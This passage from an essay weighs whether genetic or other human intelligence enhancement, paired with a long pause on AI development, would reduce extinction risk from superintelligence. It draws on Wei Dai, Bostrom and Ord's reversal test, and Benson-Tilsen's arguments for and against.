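Ordinary researchers could work on alignment throughout the pause, and they might finish before the enhanced children grew up. On the timetable above, those children start work in year 32. If the problem would take ordinary researchers 25 years, enhancement comes too late to help. If it would take them 100 years, 68 years of work would remain in year 32. Enhanced researchers working five times as fast would finish that in about 14 years, which reduces the total to about 46 years.

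The case for enhancement is much stronger if ordinary people could never solve some problems, however much time they had. The computer engineer Wei Dai took this view in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011). He thought people were at best barely intelligent enough to build a superintelligence, and he expected building a safe one to take more intelligence than building a dangerous one. In the discussion that followed, he compared windmills, which people can develop by intuition and tinkering, with space shuttles, which need higher mathematics.

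Another participant replied that people rely on accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, so a less intelligent species might still build a space shuttle, only much later. The reply is persuasive for shuttles, because engineers could learn from rockets that exploded, but less so for a superintelligence if the first failure would leave no chance to try again. Researchers can still learn from failures of weaker systems, so how much enhancement would help depends partly on how well those lessons apply to a superintelligence.

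### The reversal test

Even if a pause lasted long enough, enhanced people might make AI more dangerous. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) put the burden of proof on those who object to enhancement because of its consequences. They ask objectors whether making people *less* intelligent would be good. An objector who says no is claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few of the many possible levels of intelligence can be best in this sense, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if people happened to be at one. Objectors should either explain the coincidence or suspect that they simply prefer what they are used to.

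In a second test, Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison enters the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, so people take a gene therapy that restores their intelligence. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone starts to become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would put the poison back. If people should accept the gain in this case, it is hard to see why they should refuse the same gain from gene therapy without a poisoning. The removal of lead from petrol is a similar real case, since lead lowers children's intelligence and nobody proposes putting it back to slow AI research.

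The test does not favour every change. Bostrom and Ord mention making everyone four inches taller, which would require new clothes, vehicles and buildings without any obvious benefit. People can defend a trait's present level if evolution has already found the best one, if making the change would be too burdensome, or if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. They argue that none of these defences works for intelligence. Against the defence from evolution, which resembles Algernon's law, they point out that modern medicine has made it safer to give birth to babies with larger heads.

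In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen applies the test to the risk of extinction from AI. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and that it isn't very plausible that the current level of intelligence is the safest, so making people more intelligent probably would reduce it. He acknowledges that this isn't really a proof.

The first step can be challenged. If Dai is right that people are barely able to build a superintelligence, slightly less intelligent people might never have built one and would be safer from this danger. Dai suggests that the risk of accidentally building a harmful system rises and then falls as the builders become more intelligent. Suppose people could build a dangerous superintelligence at an average IQ of 100 but a safe one only at 130. Raising the average from 100 to 110 would bring the danger closer without enabling anyone to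 avoid it, while raising it to 140 would solve the problem. Someone who holds this view can oppose a small enhancement without claiming that the present level of intelligence is best.

The transition could also do harm that later benefits can't repair. In his second essay, Benson-Tilsen suggests that laws, schools and social norms suit people as they are now, and that a sudden change could disrupt the institutions that keep dangerous research in check. Bostrom and Ord regard the harms of transition as temporary and the benefits as permanent. Their argument works well for problems such as unsuitable school curricula, but it fails if a disrupted society lets someone build a lethal machine.

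Both tests work best for small changes. Bostrom and Ord note that their conclusion becomes less definite as the change gets larger, because a wider range of values is more likely to contain the best one. They do imagine reaching a high level through many small gains, each of which looks acceptable on its own. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to enhance people slowly, but that would make the pause even longer.

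### Would enhanced people reduce the danger?

Benson-Tilsen's optimism starts from the view that giving people more power to understand and change the world is generally good. Building on this, he argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon also has to know where to cut and what to do next. In the same way, building an AI system that causes havoc takes less understanding than building one that reliably helps people. Someone trying to build any powerful AI can learn from many failures, but someone trying to build a safe superintelligence may get only one chance, so more intelligence should help the second person more. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly argues that people might create a superintelligence by trial and error but need foresight and mathematical ability to align it.

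He also expects that AI researchers would see the danger sooner if they were more intelligent. If many obviously brilliant people agreed that superintelligence was too dangerous to build, developers would find it harder to dismiss the warning. But so far, recognising the danger has not stopped Altman or Musk from building AI, because their competitors are building it too. Scher and colleagues quote Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and report that Musk takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him.

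Benson-Tilsen wrote his second essay to look for reasons that might change his mind. He doesn't believe all of them, but some worry him. The most direct reason is that enhancement would speed up AI research along with alignment research. Suppose a dangerous superintelligence is ten years away at today's pace and a solution to alignment is 30 years away. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, the dangerous system would arrive after five years and the solution after 15. For the solution to arrive first, enhancement would have to speed up alignment research more than three times as much as AI research. A complete halt to AI research removes this problem, because any progress on alignment then helps.

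The halt might not be complete, though. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas in large data centres, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas and may need little more than a home computer. Governments can find Red research by its chips and electricity use, but Blue research is much easier to hide. It also depends more on difficult ideas, so enhancement would speed it up more. Under MIRI's plan, many people would therefore be unusually good at evading the halt while it was still in force.

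Extra talent may also help alignment less than it helps AI research. An engineer with a new training method can try it the same day and combine it with other methods. In alignment, a new idea often only rules out an approach, and newcomers have to learn what earlier researchers ruled out before they can do anything useful. Benson-Tilsen's essay therefore raises the possibility that alignment gains most from a few extremely intelligent people, while AI research also gains from many slightly more intelligent ones. If so, ordinary embryo selection, which might give many children a few extra IQ points, would be the wrong kind of enhancement for MIRI's purpose.

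A further worry is value drift, in which people's aims change along with their abilities. Children much cleverer than their parents and teachers might be harder to bring up, and if other people envied or persecuted them, they might stop caring about society. Parents willing to try a controversial technology might also be unusually reckless or fond of breaking rules, and pass those attitudes on. Enhancement may also raise people's IQ without making them wiser, which Benson-Tilsen compares to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

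Yudkowsky and Soares would deal with such risks by choosing the right people to enhance. Benson-Tilsen instead assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because he considers restricting it impractical and ethically doubtful. The aims of enhanced people would then depend on what society rewards, and the present situation isn't encouraging. One commenter on his second essay points out that millions of people already have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them work on reducing the risk from AI. In his first essay, Benson-Tilsen accepts that society may steer clever people towards dangerous work, but argues that fixing this is a hard problem that needs more intelligence. Even if he is right, enhanced people would have to want to fix it before their intelligence could help.

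### Other ways to combine the two

Dai proposed much the same combination in 2011. He suggested investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce more people of von Neumann's ability, and trying to delay all significant AI work until they grew up. He thought that if something went wrong, the future would at least be more likely to reflect some human values. He did not say how to maintain the delay. If such a programme had begun at once, its oldest children would now be about 14.

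At the time, Yudkowsky preferred to work on safe AI directly. In an essay quoted in the discussion of Dai's proposal, he compared building AI with building a Boeing 747, and enhancing people with inflating a bird to the same size. He argued that if AI was easier to build, waiting for enhancement could be fatal. He added that he might change his mind if someone found a safe and powerful way to enhance people. Nobody has demonstrated one since. His present support for enhancement depends on stopping AI development.

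Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems built specifically for biotechnology might also speed up enhancement. These systems could shorten the research but not childhood, so even if they completed the seven years of laboratory work instantly, the 42-year pause would still last 35 years. They could help more with methods that work on adults, such as implants or gene editing, where nearly the whole wait is for research and trials. This approach would require a pause long enough to test the results on people, and rules that allow powerful AI tools for biology while forbidding general-purpose AI. Researchers would also have to keep discoveries about the brain from helping anyone build the machines the pause forbids.

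Some supporters think enhancement could help without a formal pause. *FAQ*, a defence of genetic enhancement on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against being too confident that AGI will arrive within a decade or two. If AGI takes 40 years, the first enhanced children could be ready in time. The speed of AI progress in 2026 makes that much time harder to count on.

According to the same defence, visible progress on enhancement could make people less eager to build AGI. Benson-Tilsen argues in his first essay that if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, fewer people would want to gamble on a superintelligence to do it. Until those geniuses exist, this would work only if people were willing to wait for them. A company that expects to sell a new model next year has little reason to wait for children who will finish university in the 2050s. Rival companies or governments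 might even hurry, fearing that enhanced people would overtake or stop them. Voters might be more patient, since a ban on superintelligence is easier to support if people can see another way to get the cures superintelligence might bring.
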